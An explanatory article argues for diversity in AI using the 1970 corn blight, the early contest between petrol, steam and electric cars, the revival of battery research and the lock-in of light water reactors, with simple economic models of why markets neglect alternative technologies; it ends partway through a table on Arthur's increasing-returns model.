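# Technological monocultures and the case for preserving diverse approaches in artificial intelligence

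## The argument that one dominant technology is fragile

A technological monoculture is a field in which one design does nearly all the work that several could do. The term comes from agriculture, where it means a large area planted with one crop or variety. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all cars ran on combustion engines, and in the 2020s nearly all leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. Some economists and researchers in science policy argue that such a field is fragile. If the dominant design turns out to have a serious defect, everything built on it has the defect too, and there may be no alternative to switch to.

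### The corn crop of 1970

American farmers experienced this with corn. Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the seed-bearing plants must not pollinate themselves. Seed companies used to send crews to pull off those plants' tassels, the pollen-bearing flowers at the top. From the early 1960s, many companies saved the crews' wages by switching to lines with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a genetic trait that leaves a plant without viable pollen. By 1970, 85 to 90 percent of American corn carried the trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

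The trait also made plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. The strain, race T, spread through the southeastern states between February and June 1970, blew into the Corn Belt on moist winds, and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The harvest was about 700 million bushels, or just under 15 percent, below the forecast of 4.8 billion. Drought caused some of the shortfall, and Bauer thought the blight's share was hard to estimate. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15 percent of the crop and $1 billion; *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives 16 percent, or about $8 billion in current terms.

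At least 85 percent of the country's corn crop had the defect, but the blight destroyed only about 15 percent of the crop. The blight needed warm, damp weather as well as susceptible plants and a virulent fungus, and dry conditions in the western Corn Belt held it back. Farmers farther east lost nearly the whole crop in many fields.

Recovery was quick. Corn with ordinary cytoplasm resisted the fungus, and seed companies still knew how to produce it, so they went back to pulling tassels, at extra cost. For the 1971 season, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, they had resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half a crop, and some farmers had to plant grain saved from their own bins. The fungus had survived the winter, and by mid-July observers had detected it in 600 counties, according to NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974). Yet 1971 brought record yields.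 Bauer attributes them mostly to the weather, since a warm, dry spring let farmers plant early and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the disease. In Kentucky, where most of the seed already lacked the trait, Poneleit and Evans's *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test* (1971) still recorded severe damage to the plants that had it. By 1972, after one cycle of seed production, the solution was in place, and the average yield was 10 percent higher than in any earlier year, according to Pataky's *The Corn Blight of 1970* (2020).

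Full recovery from the disaster took two years, including a summer of lucky weather. The crop was still only partly converted in July 1971, and a hot, wet month would have put the unconverted part at risk.

### The argument in four premises

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos 2022, first released in 2020) makes the same argument about AI, calling it resilience. A field with one design is more vulnerable to a change in circumstances, including the discovery of an unexpected defect, if it has no other technology to switch to. The paper's main example is the combustion engine. Society's reliance on it came into question long after it had beaten steam and electricity, as oil reserves were depleted and people recognized carbon dioxide's effect on the climate. The paper also cites nuclear reactors, where early military demand locked the industry into a design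 less suitable for civilian use.

The dominant design they worry about is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data by repeatedly adjusting their connection strengths to reduce error. They list several weaknesses. Deep learning systems generalise poorly beyond their training data, which makes them unsafe in novel situations and vulnerable to attack by malicious users. These systems also need a great deal of computing power, which produces emissions, and they work best with datasets too large for anyone to clear of personal information and prejudice.

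Klinger and colleagues give two further reasons for diversity. One is inclusion, because a single design rarely suits everyone. Schools, for example, have much less data for training a neural network than advertisers do. The other is creativity, because inventors often recombine old ideas, as when AlphaGo's makers combined deep learning with traditional tree search to play Go. Both may be good reasons, but they would apply even if the dominant technology never failed.

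Resilience does depend on something going wrong, and on rather a lot being true at once:

1. The dominant design has a shared defect, a flaw present in every copy or version because of something they have in common.
2. People find the defect only after the design has come to dominate.
3. No ready substitute exists, meaning no alternative developed far enough to take over when the dominant design fails.
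4. Markets and researchers, left alone, will not maintain one.

The corn crop and the combustion engine had different kinds of defects. Blight killed the corn, while combustion engines kept running but caused harm that fell mostly on people other than their drivers. The second kind of defect leaves more time to respond but gives each user less reason to do so.

The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) states that genetic uniformity does not by itself make a crop vulnerable, and that farmers want uniformity in many traits. It also describes how a fungus virtually destroyed the American chestnut, whose trees were genetically varied but shared one weakness. The Council regards such cases as unusual. Still, anyone who applies the resilience argument to a technology has to identify a shared flaw, or at least give some reason to expect one beyond the technology's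 large market share.

If people learn about a defect early, they can choose another design or fix the flawed one before much depends on it. Corn breeders did not know about the side effect when they put the trait into their hybrids, so *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful advance and rejects the textbook version in which breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake. But some of this seemingly undiscoverable risk was already known elsewhere. Bruns dates the discovery of the new strain to 1961, in the Philippines, before the trait had taken over American fields. By the autumn of 1969, Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, had seen symptoms in the United States, too late to change the seed for the next season.

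A technology's dominance can also make its defects worse. When farmers plant one crop variety over a large area, a pest has only one set of genes to overcome, and any strain that does so has an abundant food supply. Something similar should hold for software and AI, because attackers choose their targets and can gain more by breaking a widely used system. It probably does not hold for reactors, since a reactor's pipes do not corrode faster when other reactors use the same kind.

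The premise that no substitute is available was false for corn. Ordinary seed resisted the disease, and companies could make more of it within a year or so. This was partly luck, because the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had a new hybrid that it hadn't yet converted to the Texas trait. The National Research Council warns that replacement varieties are often readily available in industrialised countries but may not be in developing ones, where breeding and seed production can be limited or nonexistent. The same fungus and trait could therefore have done far more lasting harm in a developing country.

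### Why a market might let the alternatives go

Private firms may not keep substitutes for a dominant technology alive on their own, and *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) models why. In the model, a researcher divides their time between two technologies, for example petrol cars, which sell today, and electric cars, which may replace them later. Improving the petrol car earns money immediately, while improving the electric car earns nothing until the market switches. By then somebody else has probably made a better one, and under ordinary patent rules a sufficiently inventive successor owes the first researcher no royalties. Society still benefits from the first researcher's work because the successor built on it, but the researcher has no reason to count that benefit when choosing what to work on.

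In symbols, let x be the share of time spent on the current technology and h(x) the chance that the work succeeds. Let p be the chance that the market switches, and v the chance that someone else improves on the invention first. The researcher does best by choosing x so that

h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v)

The left side is the return on spending a little more time on the current technology, and the right side is the return on spending it on the alternative. As v approaches 1, the right-hand factor goes to zero, while the left side still includes the 1, which is the money earned before anyone catches up, so the researcher abandons the alternative. A planner who cared about total output would also count the value of later improvements. If each improvement has size λ, this adds (1 − p)v(1 + λ) inside the left bracket and pv(1 + λ) on the right.

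To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose p is 50 percent, v is 80 percent, each improvement raises quality by 20 percent, and the chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent. The researcher then gives the alternative less than 1 percent of their time, while the planner would give it about 12 percent. Kortum, in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, restates the result by asking why we don't have better electric cars by now.

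Klinger and colleagues add that technologies tend to become more attractive as more people use them, an effect called increasing returns. Skills, infrastructure and compatible products accumulate around the leading technology. This can lead to lock-in, where the dominant design is too expensive to abandon even if another would have been better.

Acemoglu points out that differences among researchers partly offset this tendency. Some are better suited to the neglected technology, expect the market to switch sooner than others do, or prefer to work on it, so some research on it continues. In the model, these differences narrow the gap but do not close it.

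Acemoglu also warns in a footnote that finding several episodes in which more diverse investment would have paid off does not prove that more diversity was a good bet beforehand, because those episodes leave out all the alternatives that would have used up money and failed. This warning applies to nearly every historical case in this debate. In an OECD essay that uses the word "monocultures" for this problem, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that concentrating on one AI design may be efficient, since it keeps people out of dead ends, and that nobody has measured how much resilience a narrower field loses. They rely instead on portfolio theory from finance, according to which an investor who holds many different assets runs less risk than one who holds a single asset. The size of that reduction in risk depends on how different the assets are.

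### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, gives the standard vocabulary for this. Stirling compared how ecologists, economists, energy planners and others use the word "diversity" and found three properties underneath it:

- Variety is the number of types.
- Balance is how evenly the total divides among them.
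- Disparity is how different the types are from each other.

A diverse field needs several approaches that differ from one another and are reasonably balanced. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, because beetles are so alike. Similarly, an electricity system that runs in equal parts on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one that runs in equal parts on coal, nuclear and renewable energy, even though it has four sources rather than three. If one of three very different sources supplies 90 percent of the power, the other two may add little diversity.

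Of the three, disparity is the easiest to overlook because it is the hardest to count. By the National Research Council's figures for 1969, American corn breeders had 197 publicly released inbred lines to draw on, and hybrids made from six of them covered 71 percent of the corn land. That is decent variety with poor balance, which was a familiar kind of problem. In the spring of 1970, Hooker observed that the many lines in use gave the hybrids genetic variability, but that the cytoplasm of the American crop was essentially uniform. Because the fungus attacked the corn regardless of inbred line, cytoplasm was the one attribute that mattered, and its disparity was close to zero.

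Stirling stresses that disparity can't be measured neutrally, because it depends on which differences one thinks are important. For resilience, the important difference is the one that keeps a defect from spreading, and nobody knows which that is before the defect appears. The best anyone can do is look for designs that differ in many respects and hope that the relevant difference is among them.

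### Four levels of diversity in AI

The disparity among AI systems depends largely on the level at which one compares them. Most systems that people now call AI are language models, which are deep learning systems trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A customer choosing among them can find diversity at four levels.

- The supplier is the company or laboratory that trains a system and offers it to others.
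- The model is the particular trained system. One supplier usually has several, and a great many products can run on the same one.
- The architecture is the plan of the network: what its parts compute and how they connect. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer.
- The paradigm is the basic way of building AI. Deep learning is one. Another is symbolic AI, in which people build systems from explicit rules, logic and search instead of learned connection strengths. It was the leading approach from the 1950s, and in the 1980s it produced "expert systems", programs that encoded the knowledge of human specialists.

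A hospital might check every automated summary of a patient's notes with a second language model from a different company. This protects the hospital if one company goes bankrupt or botches an update. But both models rely on deep learning, and they may also share the transformer architecture. The second model therefore offers much less protection against weaknesses that come from learning patterns from data, which are the subject of most of Klinger and colleagues' criticisms of deep learning. To guard against those weaknesses, the hospital would need a different kind of checker, perhaps a program with written rules about doses and drug interactions, which would probably fail in different ways.

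Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is a monoculture, because one counts suppliers and sees a competitive market while the other looks at paradigms and sees one design used for nearly everything. The number of suppliers is the right measure for some defects but nearly irrelevant for others.

### What diversity changes, in numbers

Comparing two cases shows the benefits and limits of having several designs. In the first, a single design provides the entire supply of something and has a 4 percent chance each year of a defect that disables it completely. In the second, four designs each provide a quarter of the supply, and each has the same 4 percent chance of such a defect.

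The average loss is 4 percent of supply a year whether there is one design or four. A single design loses the whole supply in 4 percent of years. With four designs, each loses its quarter of the supply in 4 percent of years, an average of 1 percent of the total per design.

The chance of losing everything in the same year is 4 percent with one design, or once in 25 years. If there are four designs, each with the same 4 percent chance of failing independently, it falls to 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04, which is about 0.00026 percent, or once in roughly 390,000 years.

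Real designs seldom fail independently. They may use the same parts or the same data, and their makers may have studied the same textbooks. Failures that occur together more often than independence would predict are called correlated failures. Suppose a quarter of each design's 4 percent chance of failure comes from shared defects that disable all four designs at once. The chance of losing all four is then at least 1 percent, and the possibility that four separate defects coincide adds almost nothing to it.

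| | One design | Four independent designs | Four designs, a quarter of defects shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss of supply | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of losing some supply in a year | 4% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Chance of losing all supply in a year | 4% | 0.00026% | 1% |

If the designs failed independently, total loss would be about 15,600 times less likely than with a single design, but a modest overlap in defects reduces that factor to four. Adding a fifth or a tenth design would hardly help, because the 1 percent chance of a shared failure would remain. Only a design without the shared flaw would help much, so the benefit again depends on disparity.

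Arguments for diversity tend to leave out the middle row of the table. With four designs, something goes wrong in about one year in seven, compared with one in twenty-five for a single design. Choosing diversity means accepting more frequent small losses in exchange for a lower chance of total loss, while the average loss stays the same.

That is a good trade when harm grows faster than the share of supply lost. Losing a quarter of the electricity supply means rationing, while losing all of it means that hospitals and water pumps stop. If losing everything were only four times as bad as losing a quarter, the four designs would offer no advantage. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the loss, so that losing one quarter causes 1 unit of harm, two quarters 4, three quarters 9, and everything 16. The average yearly harm is then 0.64 units with one design, 0.18 with four independent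 ones, and 0.29 with four that share a quarter of their defects. Using four designs would be worth an extra expense equivalent to up to 0.46 units a year if they were fully independent, and up to 0.35 if they partly overlapped.

Stirling writes that diversity rarely comes without drawbacks, because diversifying on purpose means supporting options that one believes perform worse and giving up some standardisation and economies of scale. The calculation above left out the difference in performance by treating all four designs as equally reliable. If the three alternatives each had an 8 percent chance of failure instead of 4, the average loss with four independent designs would rise from 4 to 7 percent of supply. The chance of total loss would still be very low, at about 0.002 percent a year, but users would get worse service on average, and at least one design would fail in about one year in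 four.

The numbers also leave out how long a loss lasts. The corn growers had only one design in the field, but they could bring back an older method within a couple of seasons. A ready substitute like that doesn't prevent the first bad year, but it limits how many follow, and keeping one in reserve may cost far less than running several designs side by side. If the substitute would take ten years to develop, a total failure means ten years without supply, so it makes sense to pay much more for an alternative beforehand.

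## Petrol, steam and electric cars

The combustion engine, Klinger and colleagues' main example, had serious competitors at the start. In 1900, when the United States Census Bureau counted motor vehicles for the first time, American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, gives the census figures:

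| Power source | Cars made in 1900 | Share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1,681 | 40% | $682 |
| Electricity | 1,575 | 38% | $1,822 |
| Petrol | 936 | 22% | $938 |

Steam cars burned petrol or paraffin to heat water, and the steam drove the car. Electric cars ran on lead-acid batteries. Petrol cars burned the fuel inside the engine. They were smelly and noisy, and drivers had to start them with a crank that took strength to turn and could injure them. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014) quotes the historian David Kirsch's guess that leading engineers of the time expected a breakthrough in batteries to put electric cars everywhere, and thought petrol would never have more than 2 percent of the market.

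Petrol cars took the lead within about two years. By 1904 American car production had grown fivefold, to 21,692, and Olds Motor Works, which made petrol cars, built more than all the steam and electric manufacturers combined.

### Why petrol won

Steam cars lost mainly because they used more fuel. In a 1902 trial in the United States, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and petrol cars 16.1, and many of the steam cars also used about a gallon of water per mile. Foreman-Peck argues that Americans could put up with this for a while because their petrol cost about half as much as Europe's and steam cars, which needed no gearbox, were cheap to build. But as cars became more reliable, people drove them farther, and fuel came to matter more than the purchase price. The number of companies entering the American steam car business fell from 34 in 1901 to 6 in 1904. Steam lost despite an early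 lead, when one steam car, the Locomobile, outsold every petrol car of its day.

The electric car's weak point was its battery. Rhodes gives a typical range of 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads, followed by many hours of charging. These limits mattered less in cities, where the Electric Vehicle Company planned to run 12,000 electric taxis. It built about 2,000, with one-ton batteries that workers had to swap after each trip, and defaulted in 1907. Kirsch thinks people blamed the technology, perhaps unfairly, for what was partly a bad business plan. Thomas Edison also unintentionally hurt the electric car by announcing in 1901 that a much better battery was close. Apart from a false start in 1903, the battery didn't go on sale until 1909, and it wasn't a dramatic improvement. Kirsch argues that many people who wanted an electric car in those years bought a petrol car or no car at all.

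Petrol cars kept getting cheaper and easier to use. Ford's Model T cost about $850 in 1908 and $600 in 1912, the year Cadillac began selling cars with an electric starter instead of a crank. Detroit Electric, the most prolific American maker of electric cars, built only 13,000 between 1907 and 1939, according to the IEEE History Center (2025).

The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen put more weight on the electricity supply. For their 2021 study, which they describe in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they matched data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models from 1895 to 1942 with information on roads, petrol and electricity, and modelled how manufacturers chose which kind of car to build.

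Electric cars cost more than petrol cars on average, mostly because they were luxury models. For the same performance, the two cost about the same. According to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), the study also found that electric car makers tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early. It found that their cars did best in cities with many paved roads, because heavy batteries made them hard to drive on bad roads.

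Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the United States already had the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922 in 1902. With the 1922 supply, electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market, according to *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021). Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided system most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in touring and the countryside. They estimate that it could have cut carbon dioxide emissions per mile by up to 75 percent in 1940.

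The simulation suggests that petrol cars won because of the conditions of the time. But an electricity grid built twenty years earlier is a very large change to history, so the simulation gives little support to the idea that a small accident could have made electric cars win instead.

Foreman-Peck also doubts that historical accidents mattered much, but thinks petrol was the better technology. Between 1895 and 1904, 68 percent of new car makers in the United States chose petrol, as did 85 percent in Germany, 88 percent in Britain and 91 percent in France. If steam had had an even chance of winning in each country, independent of the others, it would have lost in all four only 6 percent of the time.

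The countries weren't that independent, though. By Foreman-Peck's own account, American companies adopted European designs, and in 1905 Henry Ford was studying a part from a crashed French car to learn why its steel was so strong. The national differences also fit Taalbi and Nielsen's explanation fairly well. Germany had a strong electricity industry, and 13 percent of its new car makers chose electric power, about twice the share in Britain or France. When a national grid made British electricity cheaper in the 1930s, Britain adopted electric delivery vehicles, such as milk floats, more enthusiastically than other countries did. Mom (1997) argues that the reasons for the electric car's failure differ by period, place and type of vehicle, which seems right because electric vehicles suited some city jobs well.

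Economists still argue over whether this was a case of lock-in, but the resilience argument doesn't depend on the answer, because petrol may have been the best choice in 1905 and still have left society vulnerable later.

### The defects that emerged later

Buyers in 1900 knew that petrol cars were noisy and smelly and had to be started with a hand crank. But the defects that later turned governments against petrol became serious only when there were millions of cars.

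Air pollution was the first problem with petrol cars to bring regulation. In 1967 the federal government gave California the power to set its own emission limits for new vehicles, according to Eisler's *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (2021). By then petrol cars had dominated for about sixty years. Dependence on oil became an urgent problem when prices jumped in October 1973. Carbon dioxide came last, and American air quality laws still did not limit it when governments signed the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997.

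Car makers could reduce the pollution that causes smog without giving up petrol. They added catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, although California's air was still poor in the late 1980s. They had no such fix for carbon dioxide, because burning petrol produces it. A more efficient engine emits less per mile, but only a different fuel or power source can eliminate these emissions. Petrol cars therefore fit well with the premise that people discover a design's defects after it has come to dominate, and at least one defect, the carbon dioxide emissions, was inherent in the design.

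### How the electric car came back

Seed companies replaced the vulnerable corn within two years because they still knew how to produce the older kind. Car makers in 1967 could not go back to their older electric cars, because the models of 1912 could not compete with modern petrol cars and batteries had hardly improved. Eisler (2017) explains in *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility* that once electric vehicles had disappeared from most roads, car makers needed batteries only for starting and lighting, and cheap lead-acid ones did that well enough. As a result, civilian battery research in the United States stagnated for decades.

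The lithium-ion battery, which made the modern electric car practical, began partly as electric car research. In the late 1960s, scientists at Ford invented a sodium-sulfur battery that ran at 350°C. Ford had no plans to sell the battery, but it got researchers interested in solids that ions can move through. After the 1973 oil shock, Exxon had to consider that drivers might switch to electric cars. With electric vehicles in mind, its chemist Stanley Whittingham built a battery in 1976 that worked by moving lithium ions in and out of a solid, but repeated charging could set it on fire.

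John Goodenough, a physicist at Oxford, then developed lithium cobalt oxide, a better material for one of the two electrodes. Battery companies turned it down because nobody had a suitable, safe material for the other electrode. The breakthrough came from consumer electronics, where Sony wanted to replace the nickel-cadmium batteries in its products. From 1985, Sony worked on pairing Goodenough's material with a form of carbon, drawing on work by Akira Yoshino and the chemical company Asahi Kasei.

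Researchers more than doubled the energy that lithium-ion batteries could store per kilogram between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. By 2010 they could store about 210 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 30 to 40 for lead-acid batteries. Tesla's first car, the Roadster, ran on large packs of lithium-ion cells made for electronics. Eisler calls this an expensive and problematic use of the cells, but it let a start-up build an electric car without first inventing a battery.

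Some researchers worked on batteries for electric cars throughout this period. South Africa, which the oil embargo had hit hard, ran a programme from about 1977 to 1992. The chemist Michael Thackeray started out there, developed another electrode material with Goodenough and later moved to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The battery in General Motors' Chevrolet Volt used components licensed from Argonne. In 1998 the US Department of Energy began funding research into why lithium cells with nickel-based electrodes failed, and this work influenced the cells that Panasonic made for Tesla's Model S from 2012.

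Regulation also kept car makers involved with electric cars, mostly against their will. In 1990 California required 2 percent of the largest makers' sales in the state to be emission-free in 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003. The companies lobbied against the rule, and in 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the first few years. General Motors built a small number of its electric EV-1s. Eisler, drawing on the papers of people involved, argues that the company did so to convince regulators that battery cars could not be profitable.

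Toyota's answer was the Prius, a hybrid with a petrol engine and an electric motor, which went into production in 1997. Its supplier Matsushita built the battery from nickel-metal hydride cells of a kind it already sold for electronics, so neither company would lose much if the car failed. But one bad cell among 240 would stop the hybrid system, and dust and lint in the factory kept causing defects until the companies tightened quality control.

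Credit for the lithium-ion battery can't be divided exactly. Electric car research contributed the early lithium battery and several later materials, while the consumer electronics industry provided a safe, complete product and a reason to manufacture it in large numbers. According to the European Patent Office, electric vehicles overtook consumer electronics as the main source of growth in lithium-ion inventions only in 2011. Without portable electronics, the electric car would probably have returned much later.

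*Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996) listed several things that could help the electric car escape petrol's dominance, including a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, technological breakthroughs and niche markets. The electric car eventually had help from all of these. More than one in four cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric, according to Agence Europe's *Patent filings related to battery reuse and recycling increase*, which cites a study by the EPO and the International Energy Agency (IEA). The price of electric car batteries fell by nearly 90 percent between 2010 and 2020, according to the IEA's *A rapid rise in battery innovation is playing a key role*.

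That was 58 years after California gained the power to regulate emissions, and the change is far from complete. Taalbi and Nielsen point out that each new petrol car stays on the road for about 20 years.

### Acemoglu's explanation for the delay

Acemoglu had this history in mind when he modelled research on neglected technologies. Until the 2000s, almost all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, even though many people expected the alternatives to have a large market one day.

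The simplest version of the model has two periods. Work on petrol cars can earn money in both, while work on electric cars can earn money only in the second, and only if the market has switched to electric cars and nobody has overtaken the researcher.

If the chance of success is again the square root of the time spent, so that the first hours on a project achieve the most, the condition given earlier for the best use of the researcher's time becomes a simple formula. If a is the expected payoff from a successful improvement to the petrol car, and b is the payoff from a successful improvement to the electric car, the share of time that should go to the electric car is

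b² / (a² + b²)

Suppose the chance of a switch and the chance of being overtaken are both 50 percent. The petrol payoff is 1 for immediate sales, plus 0.5 × 0.5 if petrol survives and nobody overtakes the researcher, for a total of 1.25. The electric payoff is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The researcher spends 3.8 percent of their time on the electric car.

If each improvement raises quality by 50 percent, the later inventions that the planner also counts add 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.375, to both payoffs. They become 1.625 and 0.625, and the planner gives the electric car 12.9 percent. The gap widens if others are more likely to improve on the work:

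| Chance that others improve on the work first | Researcher's time on the electric car | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 15.0% |

The researcher and the planner would agree if nobody ever built on the invention, so the gap between them comes entirely from later inventors who do. In a fast-moving field, the market therefore neglects alternatives most when early work on them is most useful.

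The planner's choice also reduces the chance of improving the petrol car only slightly. When the chance of being overtaken is 90 percent, moving from the researcher's choice to the planner's lowers that chance from nearly 100 to 92 percent, while raising the chance of improving the electric car from 5 to 39 percent. The planner still spends 85 percent of the time on petrol, so the best choice in the model, with these numbers, is a modest reserve of research on the alternative, far less than an even split.

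The two-period model makes the early work look especially valuable by assuming that nobody can improve the electric car later unless this researcher succeeds now. Batteries don't fit that assumption very well, since electronics companies improved them for their own reasons. Acemoglu's fuller model, which runs continuously instead of in two periods, allows for outside progress. It has an equilibrium in which nobody works on the alternative, but outside improvements stop it from falling more than a fixed number of steps behind.

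The size of that gap determines how much users lose when they switch. If each step raises quality by 50 percent, users who have to switch lose a third of the product's value when the alternative is one step behind and 70 percent when it is three steps behind. The development of portable electronics greatly helped the electric car by narrowing this gap, even though the car market paid for very little of the work.

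### Kortum's reply

Kortum, who discussed Acemoglu's paper at the conference where it appeared, built a simpler model and got a more extreme result. Kortum assumes that the alternative is easier to improve because fewer people have tried. Let e be how many times easier it is, s the yearly rate at which markets switch, r the rate at which people discount future income, and m the yearly rate at which research improves a product. The market then devotes this share of research to the alternative:

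((e − 1)s − r) / (e × m)

Suppose the alternative is twice as easy to improve (e = 2), the switching rate (s) is 5 percent, the discount rate (r) is 3 percent and the improvement rate is 10 percent. The market then puts 10 percent of its research into the alternative, while the planner puts in all of it. The planner does this whenever (e − 1)s is greater than r, which is also the condition for the market to do any research on the alternative.

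Kortum's planner assigns every researcher to electric cars because, in this model, the thousandth electric car researcher achieves as much as the first. The square root in the previous example gives research diminishing returns, so the planner there divides the time. In both models, the market does too little work on the alternative. But Kortum points out that the models differ on diversity, unless "diversity" just means working on the alternative. Moving every researcher from petrol to electric cars replaces one research monoculture with another.

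Kortum also questions whether fear of being overtaken keeps researchers out of a field. In Acemoglu's model, more competitors make a field less attractive because each invention earns money for a shorter time. Kortum suspects the opposite for batteries, because a large group of researchers would learn from each other, develop technologies that work together and earn enough to continue. The obstacle may therefore have been too few researchers, though Kortum calls this idea "quite speculative".

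The history of the lithium-ion battery gives it some support. Goodenough's electrode was of little use to manufacturers until others had found a safe partner for it, so progress depended on several groups solving different parts of the problem. The American research programme of 1998 relied heavily on materials from Japanese companies, which had built up their expertise in consumer electronics. And the patent on Goodenough's electrode earned a fortune for its owner, Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, so later inventors had not made it worthless by the time a market appeared. (Goodenough had signed away the rights and received nothing.)

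This is one case, and much of it also fits Acemoglu's explanation. Electronics gave battery researchers both immediate income and colleagues, so its success can't show which they had lacked earlier.

The difference affects how best to support a neglected technology. If Acemoglu is right, inventors need a reward for work that others will profit from. Research grants or prizes could provide it, and even small ones should help, since the first few researchers achieve the most. This support would have to continue until the market switches. Acemoglu also considers changing the patent system instead, but notes that full compensation would require laser companies to pay royalties to the physicists who developed quantum theory.

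If Kortum is right, small grants spread over many places could achieve almost nothing, because each group would still be too small. It would be better to fund one large programme until its researchers could support themselves and the subsidy could end. Another option is to find a product that needs the same component and can already make money. Portable electronics were such a product for batteries.

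### What the planner could have known

Acemoglu's warning about hindsight applies here because this history follows the battery that worked. Someone preparing in 1970 for the end of petrol would not have known to choose lithium. They might well have chosen Ford's sodium-sulfur battery, or fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or other fuels. By mid-1998 fuel cells were the Department of Energy's top priority in its research partnership with American car makers, and after 2001 hydrogen fuel cells became the main concern of the partnership's successor. Neither technology produced the car that ended petrol's monopoly. Such projects also cost money, and Acemoglu writes that it is difficult to know whether the market's level of diversity was the right one.

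Expert forecasts would not have shown which type of car would succeed. If Kirsch is right, engineers in 1900 expected petrol to remain a sideline. In 2014 Toyota and Daimler-Benz sold their shares in Tesla, and Rhodes quoted a retired manager of Toyota's advanced technology group predicting that the market for electric cars would stay small.

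## Nuclear reactors: one dominant design and one shared defect

Governments did much of the choosing among nuclear reactor designs, whereas individual drivers chose petrol cars. A reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat and neutrons, particles that split more atoms. Most designs use a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and a coolant to carry away the heat to make steam. Light water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) as the moderator, and some use gas or liquid metal as the coolant.

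John Lindberg writes in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that no design dominated the first decade of civilian nuclear power, and that gas-cooled reactors seemed the likely winners. Military needs had favoured them because, like heavy water reactors, they could be refuelled without being shut down, which suited the production of plutonium for weapons. Light water reactors have since become dominant, and Lindberg thinks military needs explain that too.

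### From submarines to power stations

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy. After the Second World War, the Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for long periods, but diesel engines need air. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose light water before engineers had finished studying the alternatives. The Navy also put a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf, but it proved less reliable.

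After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the American government became impatient to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. The Navy's reactor design was the most advanced available. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before anyone built a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, but it lost the argument, and Rickover's team adapted a light water reactor for the site. Specialists were still comparing designs in 1957. Cowan cites a study from that year that covered seven designs, including two types of light water reactor, and a debate from the same year in which four people from the industry argued over whether reactors should run on natural uranium or on enriched uranium, which light water reactors need.

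Westinghouse and General Electric, which had worked on the Navy's reactors, sold light water reactors to power companies. Some contracts fixed the price, so the manufacturer bore any unforeseen costs. In 1963 General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant would produce electricity for 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. American power companies ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965.

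These orders were mostly bets on future performance. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, but the average reactor that companies ordered that year was to have 926.

France had its own gas-cooled, graphite-moderated design and hoped that the rest of Europe would adopt it. But American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types already tested in the United States. According to Cowan, European governments then took the American orders as proof that light-water reactors worked, and American companies drew the same conclusion when Europeans gave up their own design.

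### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Cowan explains the lasting effect of this head start with a model from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, many buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Half of them prefer one and half prefer the other. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Both technologies have increasing returns, because their makers learn from experience and later versions work better.

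As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that power companies are choosing between light water and gas-cooled reactors. Before anyone has built either, a company values its favourite type at 10 and the other at 8. Each reactor that already exists adds 1 to the value of its type. The first seven companies might then choose as follows:

| Company | Natural preference | Value of light water | Value of gas | Choice | Reactors so far (light water, gas) |
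|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light water | 10 | 8 | Light water | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Gas | 9 | 10 | Gas | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Light water | 11 | 9 | Light water | 2, 1 |
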